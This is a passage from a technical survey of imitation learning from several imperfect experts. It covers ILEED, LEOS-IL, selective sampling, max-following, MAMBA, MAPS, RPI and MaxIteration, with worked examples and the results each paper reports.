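Expert 1 is weak in state 3 and expert 2 in state 1. Behavioral cloning blends the two experts in both states. ILEED fits ω₁ = (50, −1.79) and ω₂ = (−1.79, 50). Expert 1's expertise in state 3 is therefore σ(−1.79) = 0.143. The model predicts that expert 1 takes the third action with probability 0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857/3 = 0.40 and each of the others with probability 0.143 × 0.1 + 0.857/3 = 0.30, which matches the table. The best policy with these expertise levels has an average loss of 0.807, compared with 0.865 for the blend, so training favors that policy.

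State 1 alone is not enough to identify the best policy there, because a policy that always takes the first action, with expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1, would explain both experts' behavior equally well. Their behavior in state 2 rules this out. Neither expert ever takes the first action in state 2, so neither acts at random there, and both must have an expertise of almost 1. Since the embedding of state 2 is the sum of the other two, each expert must have a very high number for at least one skill. For expert 1, this cannot be the skill used in state 3, where expert 2 clearly does better, so it must be the skill used in state 1. Expert 1's behavior in state 1 is therefore the best policy. Beliaev and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, but their proof assumes that the learner already knows the state embeddings, which in practice it has to learn from the same recordings.

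The model also implies that every expert's most frequent action is the best one, because random errors add the same amount to each action's probability. In the example, a cloned policy that always took its most probable action would choose the first action in state 1 and the third in state 3, as ILEED's policy would. ILEED's advantage here is in its action probabilities, which matter when the learner samples its actions.

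### What ILEED's experiments found

The clearest case of a learner beating complementary experts comes from a task made of three small grid puzzles in sequence. Each of three simulated experts was perfect at one puzzle. In the other two, it followed a trained policy with probability β and otherwise acted at random. With β = 0.01, the best expert scored an average of 0.44 out of 1, behavioral cloning 0.10 and ILEED 0.70. ILEED scored 0.19 without the state embeddings and 0.10 without the record of who acted, so it needed both. With β = 0.2, ILEED beat the best expert by 0.86 to 0.76. With β = 0.5, it lost by 0.86 to 0.90 because the best expert was good at all three puzzles.

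These experts made exactly the kind of error that ILEED assumes. This was also the only experiment in which Beliaev and colleagues let expertise vary between states. In the others, they gave each expert a single expertise value, because varying it brought no improvement.

One of those other tests used ten simulated experts in a grid puzzle with obstacles. When nine of the ten acted almost entirely at random, ILEED scored 0.91 and behavioral cloning 0.18. But ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten experts were equally good and acted at random only 1% of the time. Those experts didn't differ in skill, so part of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than detecting such differences, perhaps from allowing for occasional random actions by experts.

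The results with human operators raise the same doubt. They come from robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations, and the task was to put a square nut on a peg. Two better, two average and two worse operators gave 50 demonstrations each. ILEED was compared with behavioral cloning that used a network with memory. ILEED's success rate was 7 to 8 percentage points higher than behavioral cloning's when the data came from one skill group, and 3 to 4 points higher with two groups. With all three groups, where the operators differed most, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. If ILEED worked mainly by telling good operators from bad ones, its advantage should have grown as the data included more skill groups. But the larger mixtures also contained more data, which may have helped both methods and left less room for improvement.

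In chess, ILEED's estimates of skill were more convincing than its policy. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED received the group labels but not their order, yet its expertise estimates rose with every step up in rating, from 0.921 to 0.933. Its policy lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of position per move, compared with 4.00 for behavioral cloning and 12.30 for random moves. All of these losses are very large, because the learner never saw the rules.

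### When an expert repeats the same mistake

Real errors often follow a pattern. For example, a driver may enter most bends too fast but otherwise steer normally. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared such errors with random ones in a simulated task where a robot arm carries an object to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations and tested whether seven automatic quality scores could find them. When the flaws were shaky movements, detours or early endings, the best score ranked a clean demonstration above a spoiled one 97% of the time. Removing the demonstrations it flagged raised the trained policy's success rate from 55% to 71%, about the same rate as with clean data only.

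When the arm instead dropped the object partway, the same score did little better than chance. Smooth movement even counted in favor of the spoiled demonstrations. A score based on the arm's path as well as its actions found most of them, but the policy's success rate rose only from 36% to 48%, compared with 63% with clean data. Bedi chose these errors to show the weakness of scores based on actions alone, so the figures don't show how common such errors are among real operators.

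Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to ILEED for this reason in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Their method, LEOS-IL, replaces the random actions in ILEED's model with an unknown bad policy. In the new model, each recorded state-action pair from expert i comes from the best policy with probability αᵢ and otherwise from the bad policy. The experts share both policies and differ only in αᵢ.

This lets a learner estimate the quality of a recorded pair by predicting which expert it came from. Suppose expert 1 has α = 0.9, expert 2 has α = 0.1, and each contributed half of the recordings. If a pair is good with probability x, the probability that it came from expert 1 is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. If a classifier puts that probability at 0.74, the estimate of x is 0.8.

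In the offline stage, the algorithm starts with random values of αᵢ. It trains a scoring model f(s, a), which estimates x for each pair, to predict which expert recorded each pair. It then resets each αᵢ to the share of expert i's pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats the training and reset. If the αᵢ end up nearly identical, it starts again from new random values.

The classifier's output doesn't show which of the two policies is the good one. If expert 1 had α = 0.1 and expert 2 had α = 0.9, the same output of 0.74 would mean x = 0.2, and the data would fit equally well. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal. Pan, Lu and colleagues resolve it by asking a person to check the labels of five pairs and flipping all the scores if most of the labels are wrong. Checking one pair worked about as well.

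In the online stage, the learner practices in a simulator and improves by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The reward for each action is −ln(1 − f(s, a)), where f(s, a) is the action's score, so a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3 and a score of 0.5 gets 0.7. The scoring model continues to train, using the learner's attempts as examples of bad behavior, and the algorithm keeps relabeling the highest-scoring recordings as good. It stops relabeling once the labels settle, because a skilled learner's attempts would otherwise train the model to score good driving as bad.

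The tests used four simulated robots that walk, run or swim. Each of six experts mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early, poor version of that policy, using αᵢ between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows average total rewards.

| Robot | Fully trained policy | LEOS-IL | ILEED, last five checkpoints | ILEED, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 6,085 | 1,428 | 2,189 |
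| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 8,751 | 1,526 | 3,546 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 305 | 17 | 345 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 3,959 | 440 | 1,439 |

LEOS-IL did far better than ILEED, except against ILEED's best checkpoint in Swimmer, which a learner could not identify without seeing the rewards. Simulator access alone doesn't explain the gap, because GAIL, an older method that also trains in the simulator but treats all recordings as good, scored only 1,387 in Ant. However, the data fit LEOS-IL's assumptions as exactly as the three-puzzle data fit ILEED's. There were also no different strengths for LEOS-IL to combine, because every good action came from the same policy.

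In a second test, all six experts had an αᵢ between 0.05 and 0.15. After the offline stage, only 52% of the pairs that the scoring model labeled as good in Ant were actually good, but the online stage raised this to 98%. That correction depended on a setting for the share of recordings to label as good, which Pan, Lu and colleagues matched to the true share of 10%. When they set it to 20%, the reward in Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,756. A developer with real recordings wouldn't know the true share, and the results suggest guessing low.

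### Following the experts who are confident

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner ask the experts questions while it practices. The experts' answers are noisy. An expert's margin in a state is the probability of its most likely answer minus the probability of its second most likely. The margin measures how consistently the expert answers, not how sure it claims to be. Sekhari and colleagues assume that experts are reliable where their margins are large.

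A learner can combine the experts by ignoring those whose margin is below a threshold and taking a majority vote among the rest. Suppose three of five drivers choose left with probability 0.52 and right with probability 0.48, and the other two choose right with probability 0.9. A plain majority vote on each driver's most likely choice gives left, by three to two. With a threshold of 0.3, only the two consistent drivers count, and the learner goes right. With policy mixing, the learner would go right about 65% of the time.

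The learner doesn't know the margins in advance. It fits a model of each expert's answers and asks a question only when errors in those models could still change its choice. Sekhari and colleagues prove a limit on its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a policy that applies the voting rule with perfect knowledge of every expert. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit over many episodes of H steps is

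H · N + (H/ε²) · C

N is the number of steps at which the perfectly informed policy would face a vote so close that errors of size ε in the models could change the result. C measures the difficulty of learning to predict the experts, added up over all experts and steps. If the vote is never that close, N is zero and the limit barely grows with the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. Halving ε quadruples the second term, so experts who are only slightly consistent take much longer to learn from. The limit on the number of questions has the same form, except that each expert's part of C is multiplied by a measure of the models' complexity.

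Near ties count only in states that the perfectly informed policy would visit, so the experts can be unsure in states that only a learner making mistakes would reach without weakening the guarantee. But the proof shows only that the learner will do about as well as the voting rule, so if the consistent experts are wrong, the learner will be wrong too.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that when experts are noisy, the number of recordings needed to learn from recordings alone can, in the worst case, double with every added step, even if the expert has a clear preference in every state. For example, a driver who picks the right one of two actions 62.5% of the time gets through 20 steps without an error about once in 12,000 attempts, so the recordings rarely show the states that good driving leads to.

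The experiments used Cart Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers divided the cart's distance from the center into as many as five bands and gave each band one expert, who acted correctly there and at random elsewhere. When there were two or more experts, none could do the task alone, but the learner succeeded by following whichever expert had the largest estimated margin. It beat both a version that queried the experts for noisy answers at every step and another method, MAMBA, which uses the reward but favors experts who do well when left in control until the end of the episode. These experts were consistent exactly where they were right, which is the best possible case for a rule based on margins. The algorithm covered by the proofs is also too slow for most neural networks, so the experiments used an approximation.

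### What each method needs, and where it fails

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, do not rate experts. They assume that all the experts are trying to show the same policy and that each recorded action is close to the intended one. Their method, Counter-BC, may replace any action with another within a distance Δ to find the most consistent policy these replacements allow. A larger Δ suits less skilled experts. The table compares what information the four methods need.

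| Method | Who acted | Experts in the same states | New answers from experts | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LEOS-IL | Yes | Some overlap | One to five labels | Yes |
| Confident majority | Yes | No, the learner asks all of them | Many | Yes |
| Counter-BC | No | Similar states | No | No |

ILEED fails when most experts share a consistent mistake. Suppose three drivers who learned in Britain and two French drivers each come to a roundabout in France, where the possible actions are left, right and stop. The British drivers always turn left, and the French drivers always turn right, which is correct. If ILEED treats left as the best action, it gives the British drivers an expertise of 1 and the French drivers 0, for an average loss of (2 ln 3)/5 = 0.44. If it treats right as the best action, the loss is (3 ln 3)/5 = 0.66. ILEED picks the lower loss, so it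 models the French drivers as acting at random. The confident majority also goes left, since all five drivers have the largest possible margin. Further questions would only make the learner more certain of the wrong action.

ILEED also needs experts to visit the same states. If only one expert drives on a road and acts inconsistently there, the data may fit a skilled driver with several good options just as well as a poor driver who misses the one right action.

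LEOS-IL fails on complementary experts with the same overall skill. Suppose the taxi driver is right only in town, the truck driver is right only on highways, and each is right half the time, so both have α = 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of 0.5 that the taxi driver recorded a pair, whether the pair is good or bad, so the learner can't use who acted to judge a pair's quality. If the taxi driver were right more often overall, LEOS-IL would tend to favor the taxi driver's actions on highways too.

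Counter-BC fails when experts choose different good actions. In the example of the two drivers who avoid the obstacle by steering 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, a Δ of 20 degrees lets the method replace both actions with driving straight at the obstacle. With a smaller Δ, no single action is within Δ of both.

### Does leaving out weak demonstrations help?

A simpler response to unequal experts is to score whole demonstrations and train only on the best. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several such scores in *CuraEval*, using the same nut-and-peg dataset as Beliaev and colleagues. A diffusion policy trained on the shortest half of the 300 demonstrations succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. No selection of demonstrations was significantly better than the full set, although the results are too uncertain to rule out gains of several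 percentage points.

These results make ILEED's tie on the full dataset less surprising. If removing the weaker operators' recordings doesn't help, there may be little to gain from identifying those operators. Their recordings all end in success and probably include some useful states that the better operators never reached.

Some scores also measure something other than what their users intend. One meant to detect jerky movement ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length, and Xu and colleagues prove that the score would not change if the positions in a recording were shuffled. Another, which rewards variety, kept 75 demonstrations, 51 of them by the weakest operators and two by the best. The policy trained on those 75 succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for policies trained on random sets of the same size.

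CUPID uses trial runs with known outcomes to estimate how much each demonstration contributes to success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that CUPID produced better policies than a score based on the demonstrations' quality, even though it kept demonstrations that looked worse to people. Xu and colleagues found that their own version of CUPID did not significantly outperform random selection or using all the data.

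Small studies can easily give the wrong answer about which demonstrations to trust. In an early evaluation by Xu and colleagues, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they re-evaluated the same three training runs with more trials, a new random seed and a different rule for choosing checkpoints, the same filtering lowered the rate from 80.5% to 79.5%.

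## When does following the best expert in each state beat them all?

A learner that receives rewards can measure which expert does best from a given state. It lets each expert in turn take over in that state and finish the task, then compares their total rewards. Unlike MEGA-DAgger's score, these totals also reflect crashes that happen much later. The experts must be able to take over wherever the learner has ended up, which is easy for a control program in a simulator but hard for a person on a real road.

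Max-following means taking the action of whichever expert has the highest value in the current state. With exact values, it never does worse than the best expert, and it does better when the expert with the highest value changes along the way. In practice, the learner has to estimate the values, and small errors can eliminate the gain.

### Max-following and one-step look-ahead

Suppose a task lasts T steps and the state includes the number of steps left. Let Vₖ(s) be the value of state s if expert k stays in control until the end. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, compare the experts through the function

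f(s) = maxₖ Vₖ(s)

The max-aggregated baseline at a state s is the total reward the learner can expect if it picks the best expert at s and lets that expert act until the end.

Max-following picks an expert in the same way but picks again at every step. Cheng and colleagues also define a policy that looks one step ahead. It takes the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + E[f(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The literature calls this policy max-aggregation. It may take an action that no expert would take, and it uses only the experts' values, so the learner never has to see what they did.

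Simpler methods can fail badly. A fixed mixture of experts can perform poorly if even one of them does. Multiplying the experts' action probabilities fails when two deterministic experts disagree, because every action then gets a probability of zero. Imitating the expert with the highest overall return ignores which expert is best in each state.

### Why both policies match or beat every expert

The proof uses the advantage of an action, which compares taking that action now with the baseline:

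A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s)

Suppose the learner follows some policy π from state s₀ and we add up the advantages of its actions. Each step adds the baseline of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. Only the rewards and −f(s₀) remain, since f is zero once the task is over. Rearranged, this gives

V_π(s₀) = f(s₀) + E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})]

The performance difference lemma implies that if a policy's expected advantage is nonnegative in every state, its value is at least f(s) in every state. Since f(s) is at least as high as each expert's value, the policy does at least as well as every expert.

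Max-following meets this condition. Suppose expert k has the highest value at s, so that f(s) = Vₖ(s). By definition, Vₖ(s) is the expected reward of k's next action plus E[Vₖ(s′)]. Following k therefore has an expected advantage of

E[f(s′) − Vₖ(s′)]

which can't be negative, because f is the highest of the experts' values. The look-ahead policy takes the action with the highest advantage of all, so its advantage can't be negative either.

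The same expression shows where max-following gains value. A step adds nothing if the expert the learner just followed is still the best in the next state. If another expert is better there, the step adds the difference between their values in that state. From a given starting state, max-following therefore beats the best expert only if it sometimes reaches a state where another expert is better than the one it just followed. If the starting state varies, it can also gain by following different experts from different starting states.

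### Two shuttle drivers

*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a row, like the west, middle and east stops of a shuttle bus. Each trip between neighboring stops takes one step and earns 1 point. One driver always heads east and waits at the east stop, and the other always heads west and waits at the west stop. The bus starts in the middle with 10 steps left.

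Either driver alone earns 1 point. Max-following may start with either driver, since both are worth 1 in the middle. If the bus goes east first, the eastbound driver is worth 0 at the east stop and the westbound driver is worth 2, so the policy switches drivers and the bus returns to the middle. Both drivers are worth 1 there again, and the policy switches at whichever end stop the bus reaches next. The bus moves on every step and earns 10 points, the most possible.

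The lemma gives the same total. The baseline at the start is 1. The bus reaches an end stop after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps. The new driver is worth 2 points more than the old one the first four times, and 1 point more the last time, when only one step is left. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10.

Policy mixing also beats both drivers here. If the learner flips a coin at every step to decide which driver to follow, the bus earns 6.9 points on average, because it sometimes turns around at the ends by luck. Mixing works here because neither driver can do lasting harm.

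Cheng and colleagues give a similar example in which one expert turns left at every junction and the other turns right. Each earns ½. Switching once between them earns ¾, and switching twice earns 1, which is optimal. A developer who tested each expert from start to finish would see two equally poor experts and no reason to use both.

### Choosing an expert and improving on its action

If one expert is best in every state, max-following copies that expert and does no better than it. The look-ahead policy can still improve on that expert, even when it is the only one.

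Suppose only the eastbound driver is available. From the middle, driving east earns 1 point and takes the bus to a stop from which this driver would earn 0 more. Driving west also earns 1 point but takes the bus to a stop from which the driver would earn 2 more, for a total of 3. The look-ahead policy therefore drives west, even though its only expert never does.

At the west stop, driving east and waiting tie at 2 points. Driving east earns 1 point and puts the bus where following the driver would earn 1 more, while waiting earns nothing and leaves it where following the driver would earn 2. If the policy always drives in a tie, the bus earns all 10 points. If it always waits, the bus stands still until two steps are left and earns 3 points. Both totals beat the 1 point the driver earns.

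A learner can therefore beat its experts either by switching between them or by finding better actions than theirs. Only switching requires several experts. If a learner beats the best of several experts in an experiment, that doesn't show the learner combined their strengths unless the researchers rule out that the gain came from finding better actions.

Max-following can also fall far short of the best possible policy. Suppose a room full of rewards lies behind a locked door. One expert fetches the key but never uses it, and another opens the door if it has the key but never fetches it. Both have value 0 at the start. A third expert walks through a one-way gate to a coin worth 0.01 and is stuck there. Max-following follows the third expert and takes the coin. The look-ahead policy fetches the key if that takes one step, because the expert who opens doors has a high value in the next state,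 but one step of look-ahead isn't enough if fetching the key takes two. Hussing and colleagues use a similar small example to show that the gap to the optimal policy can be almost as large as the total reward available.

One reason to aim only for max-following is that the optimal policy can be computationally infeasible to find. Golowich and colleagues proved this in 2024 for some large problems, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even when the learner can estimate value functions accurately. Such a learner can still find a policy that competes with max-following.

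### Why neither policy always wins

Both policies match or beat the experts, but either can beat the other. The table shows a task with three left-or-right choices and a reward only at the end. One expert always goes left and the other always goes right. The first column of rewards has the same key values as an example by Cheng and colleagues. The last column changes two rewards to reverse the result.

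| Choices | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Left, right, left | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left, right, right | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Right, left, left | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right, right, right | 0 | 0.65 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

In task 1, the left expert is worth 0.60 at the start and the right expert 0, so max-following goes left. There, the right expert is worth 0.70 and the left expert still 0.60, so it goes right. The left expert is then worth 1, and max-following collects that reward. The look-ahead policy compares the baselines after the first choice, 0.70 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so it goes right and ends with 0.75.

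In task 2, the expert that goes right has a value of 0.65 at the start, so max-following goes right and ends with 0.75. The baselines after the first choice are now 0.80 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the look-ahead policy goes left and ends with 1.

Both policies can misjudge a state because the baseline assumes that one expert stays in control to the end, while the learner will choose again at every step. At the start, the baseline leaves out the reward of 1 because neither expert would reach it alone. The same weakness may explain why MAMBA, which uses this baseline, did worse than Sekhari and colleagues' method in their Cart Pole experiment.

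### Comparison with generalized policy improvement

André Barreto and colleagues developed a similar rule, generalized policy improvement, for robots and programs that already have policies for several tasks and face a new one. It takes the action with the highest value of

maxₖ Qₖ(s, a), where Qₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Vₖ(s′)]

Qₖ(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in state s and follows expert k from then on. This policy also matches or beats every expert in every state.

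Generalized policy improvement and the look-ahead policy differ in the order of the maximum and the expectation. Generalized policy improvement rates an action as if the learner had to choose the next expert before seeing the next state, while the look-ahead policy rates it as if the learner could choose afterwards. Suppose an action leads to a wet road or a dry road with equal probability. Following one driver is worth 10 on the wet road and 0 on the dry one, and following another is worth the reverse. Generalized policy improvement rates this action at 5, and the look-ahead policy rates it at 10. If a safe alternative is worth 7, generalized policy improvement takes it, while the look-ahead policy takes the uncertain action and gets 10 by choosing the right driver once the road is known.

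When every action has only one possible outcome, the two ratings are equal. Cheng and colleagues show that the rating from generalized policy improvement is never higher than theirs, so the target for their policy is always at least as high. A higher target doesn't guarantee a higher final reward, because both ratings assume that one expert stays in control after the next step.

### How MAMBA estimates the values

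The learner doesn't know the experts' values or how its actions change the state. MAMBA, the algorithm by Cheng and colleagues, learns from practice in repeated rounds:

1. The learner acts until a random moment. A randomly chosen expert then takes over and finishes the task.
2. The rewards after the handover serve as examples for a network that predicts that expert's value. Each expert has its own network, and the highest prediction in a state is the estimate of f.
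3. The learner performs the whole task by itself. For each step t, the algorithm calculates δₜ = rₜ + f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ), using the estimate of f.
4. It rates the action at step t by δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, and adjusts the policy to make actions with high ratings more likely.

λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count toward the rating. With λ = 0.9, a surprise ten steps later counts for 35% of its size. With λ = 0, the learner aims for one-step look-ahead. With λ = 1, the baselines cancel as in the lemma, so the rating is the total remaining reward minus f(sₜ). The experts' values then no longer affect which policy is best, and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

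Cheng and colleagues prove that after N rounds, the best policy so far has an expected return of at least

E[f(s₀)] + Δ − ε − O(β + √(ν/N))

Δ is the extra gain available from looking ahead and can't be negative. The shortfall ε arises when the learner's network can't represent the look-ahead policy. The last term contains the bias β and the variance ν of the updates. More training reduces the effect of the variance, but a lasting bias in the value estimates lowers the guarantee however long training continues.

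The experiments used four simulated tasks, two that involved balancing poles and two that involved running robots. The experts were partly trained networks, and some were very weak. In CartPole, the best scored 87 and the worst scored 9. On all four tasks, MAMBA learned faster than both reinforcement learning without experts and AggreVaTeD, an older method that looks one step ahead using only the best expert.

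Much of this improvement needed only one expert. In CartPole, MAMBA with λ = 0 and one expert did much better than that expert, and λ = 0.9 raised the score further. Adding weaker experts often helped, but less so for the running robots. In the pole tasks with the better sets of experts, adding experts beyond a certain number made the results worse. Cheng and colleagues explain that the learner then has to make more value estimates from the same amount of practice.

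Using several experts also protects against picking a bad one. When the researchers picked one CartPole expert at random, MAMBA learned more slowly than reinforcement learning without any expert. It learned faster when they picked several, because at least one of them was usually decent.

A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference worried that the method has to estimate values. Max-following requires only knowing which expert is best in each state, while look-ahead also requires knowing by how much, because it weighs an immediate reward against the value of the next state. Another reviewer asked how bad the experts could be. Cheng and colleagues answer in the paper that experts who act completely at random would not be useful.

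### Choosing which expert to run

MAMBA spends as much practice on the worst expert as on the best. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, therefore changed the random choice in step 1. Their method, MAPS, runs the expert with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted value plus a margin for uncertainty. If the states are few enough to count visits, the margin is

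√(2T² ln(2/δ) / nₖ(s))

where nₖ(s) is the number of times expert k has taken over in state s, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The margin shrinks as the learner gains experience with an expert, so it stops running an expert once even the optimistic estimate is too low. For continuous states, MAPS trains several networks for each expert and uses the spread of their predictions as the margin.

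Liu and colleagues prove limits on the number of visits needed to find the best expert in a state. With K experts, their limit for MAPS is up to K times smaller than their limit for random choice. This comparison overstates the difference, because their proof for random choice also supports a smaller limit, proportional to K/d², where d is the gap between the best expert and the runner-up. The limit for MAPS is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/dᵢ² over all experts, where dᵢ is how far expert i falls behind the best, or d for the best expert itself. If all the gaps are equal, the two limits are about the same. With ten experts, if one is close behind the best and the other eight are ten times as far behind, the limit for MAPS is about a fifth of the limit for random choice. Active choice therefore helps most when the learner can quickly rule out most of the experts.

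A variant, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand over to an expert. The learner continues until it reaches a state where the most promising expert's value is still uncertain. MAPS-SE did better than plain MAPS in a test with a running robot, but its uncertainty threshold needed careful tuning.

MAPS beat the best expert, reinforcement learning without experts, and MAMBA on three of four simulated tasks. The exception was Walker-walk, a two-legged walking task. On Cheetah-run, MAPS soon used the best expert most of the time, while MAMBA kept dividing its practice evenly among the good, mediocre and bad experts.

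### Adding the learner to the experts

After some training, the learner may be better than every expert, and imitating the best of them would then hold it back. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduces RPI, which adds the learner's current policy to the set of experts. The baseline becomes the highest value among the experts and the learner, so it rises as the learner improves.

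RPI scores each expert optimistically, by adding the margin of uncertainty to its predicted value, and scores the learner cautiously, by subtracting the margin. Suppose one expert has a predicted value of 50 ± 10, another 55 ± 2, and the learner 62 ± 8. The scores are 60, 57 and 54, so RPI runs the first expert. If more practice narrows the learner's estimate to 62 ± 1, its score rises to 61 and the learner continues by itself.

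RPI also ignores unreliable values when it rates the learner's actions. If the highest prediction in a state has a spread above a threshold, RPI uses the learner's own value as the baseline there. Early in training, the learner mostly follows the experts' values. Later, its own value is usually the highest, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. With no experts, RPI did about as well as the reinforcement learning method it builds on.

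In the main tests, with three experts per task, RPI did better than MAMBA, MAPS and reinforcement learning without experts on all eight simulated tasks. In further tests with more frequent rewards, RPI was not the best on one task, pressing a button. MAPS improved with about twice as much data, including recordings of the experts' own runs. It then beat RPI on Pendulum and matched it on Cheetah, but still lost on Walker-walk and Cartpole.

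Liu and colleagues directly tested whether several experts are better than one. On Cartpole, RPI scored 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them alone. This is weak evidence that RPI combines the experts' strengths, because in another table its score on the same task is 670 with a standard error of about 110.

### MaxIteration learns one step at a time

Hussing and colleagues aim directly for max-following, without look-ahead. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, builds the policy from the first step to the last:

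1. It runs every expert from the starting states and fits a function that predicts each expert's value there. The policy's first action is that of the expert with the highest prediction.
2. It uses this policy for one step, which produces the states that the learner will actually face next. It runs every expert from those states and fits new value functions for the second step.
3. It continues in this way until it has a choice of expert for all T steps.

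Each fit is one query to what the paper calls an oracle, here a procedure that returns a value function with a mean squared error of at most α on the given states. With K experts and T steps, the algorithm makes TK queries, so 3 experts and 100 steps require 300 queries. This count doesn't include the many practice runs each query needs.

The theorem compares the learned policy with approximate max-following policies, which in each state may follow any expert whose value is close to the highest. It guarantees that the learned policy's return is at most about ε below that of the worst such policy. A further proof shows that the worst such policy's return is at most about ε below the best expert's.

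A state is bad if some expert's value estimate there is off by ε/(2T) or more. In all other states, the learner follows an expert whose value is within ε/T of the highest, which loses at most ε over T steps. By Markov's inequality, the probability that one expert's estimate is off by ε/(2T) or more at one step is at most 4αT²/ε². Summing over K experts and T steps bounds the probability that a run reaches a bad state by 4αKT³/ε². Such a run can lose at most T points, so the expected loss from bad states is at most 4αKT⁴/ε². This equals ε when α = ε³/(4KT⁴).

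That is a very strict requirement. With 3 experts, 100 steps and ε = 1, the typical error in the value estimates has to be about 0.00003, for values as high as 100. The proof covers the worst case, and the algorithm can work with much larger errors. But the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary neural network is accurate enough.

MaxIteration only has to learn the experts' own values, which may be much simpler than the value of the combined policy. Suppose the state is a number s between 0 and 1 that never changes, and one expert earns 1 − s per step while the other earns s. Each expert's value is a straight line, but the value of max-following has a kink at s = 0.5. MAMBA's guarantee also depends on whether the learner's network can represent the look-ahead policy.

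### Reusing old robot policies

The most convincing evidence for combining different skills comes from Hussing and colleagues' tests in CompoSuite, a simulator in which robot arms handle various objects. They trained experts on 16 tasks, paired them, and gave each pair a new task that combined parts of the old ones. For example, they paired an expert that could put a box in a trash can with one that could push a plate, and the new task was to push the box.

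MaxIteration did at least as well as the better expert on every new task. On some, it succeeded although neither expert ever did. On others, it earned more reward but still failed to complete the task. It also improved more than the better expert did when trained further with the same number of practice runs, although Hussing and colleagues expect that further training to give better results if it continues for much longer. They couldn't get MAPS to work on these tasks. For practical reasons, they updated the choice of expert only once every several steps, so the tested version doesn't have the theorem's guarantee.

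Because MaxIteration has no look-ahead, its gains must come from switching between experts. The researchers also ran it on tasks from the MAPS experiments, using three experts saved at different points of the same training run. The last expert was generally better than the other two everywhere, and MaxIteration only matched it. The MAPS and RPI experiments also took their experts from different points in training, so much of those methods' lead over the best expert may come from look-ahead and ordinary reinforcement learning. It is hard to say how much, because the experts in those experiments came from two training methods and may have differed in more than overall skill.

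### What wrong values do to the guarantee

If every value estimate is off by at most e, max-following always picks an expert whose true value is within 2e of the highest. Its advantage at each step is then at least −2e, so by the lemma its return is at least f(s₀) − 2eT. The look-ahead policy has the same lower bound if it is computed from the true rewards and state transitions. With an error of 0.1 in every state, the return over 100 steps can be up to 20 points below f(s₀).

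The extra gain from switching between experts is more easily lost to small errors. Suppose one expert is worth 0 at a fork and another is worth 0.01, but the second expert's road leads to a place where switching between experts earns nearly 100. Exact max-following takes that road. An error of 0.01 can make the learner take the other road, where it earns nothing. The learner is still within 0.01 of the best expert but loses the entire gain from combining them. Hussing and colleagues use such an example to explain why they compare their algorithm with the worst approximate max-following policy.

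Picking the highest of several noisy estimates also makes the baseline too high on average. If three experts each have a true value of 50, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages 58.5. With eight experts, it averages 64. This bias is largest in states where the learner has the least data, so it can draw the learner toward them.

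RPI's results show how much unreliable values can hurt performance. The table gives RPI's scores for different thresholds on the spread of the predictions. At a threshold of 0, RPI never uses the experts' values to rate actions, while at a high threshold it uses them even when they are very uncertain.

| Task | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 253 | 291 | 251 | 53 | 81 |
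| Walker-walk | 329 | 402 | 253 | 32 | 38 |
| Pendulum | 34 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 52 |
| Cartpole | 446 | 670 | 395 | 302 | 303 |

On every task except Pendulum, three of the four, a threshold of 0.5 was best, and trusting very uncertain values was worse than ignoring the experts' values altogether. A developer would have to find the right threshold by testing.

RPI also benefited from considering how uncertain its predicted values were when it chose which policy to run. Its scores on the four tasks add up to 1,418, compared with 1,014 for a version that used only the predicted values, but Cartpole accounts for almost four fifths of that difference.

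A better expert can be less useful than a worse one. On Cheetah, RPI learned more from a single mediocre expert than from a nearly optimal one. Liu and colleagues explain that the nearly optimal expert rarely got into the bad states that a beginner reaches, so the network had little experience for predicting the expert's value there. They suspected a similar problem when MAPS failed to beat the best expert on Walker-walk.

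### Ties and rare rewards

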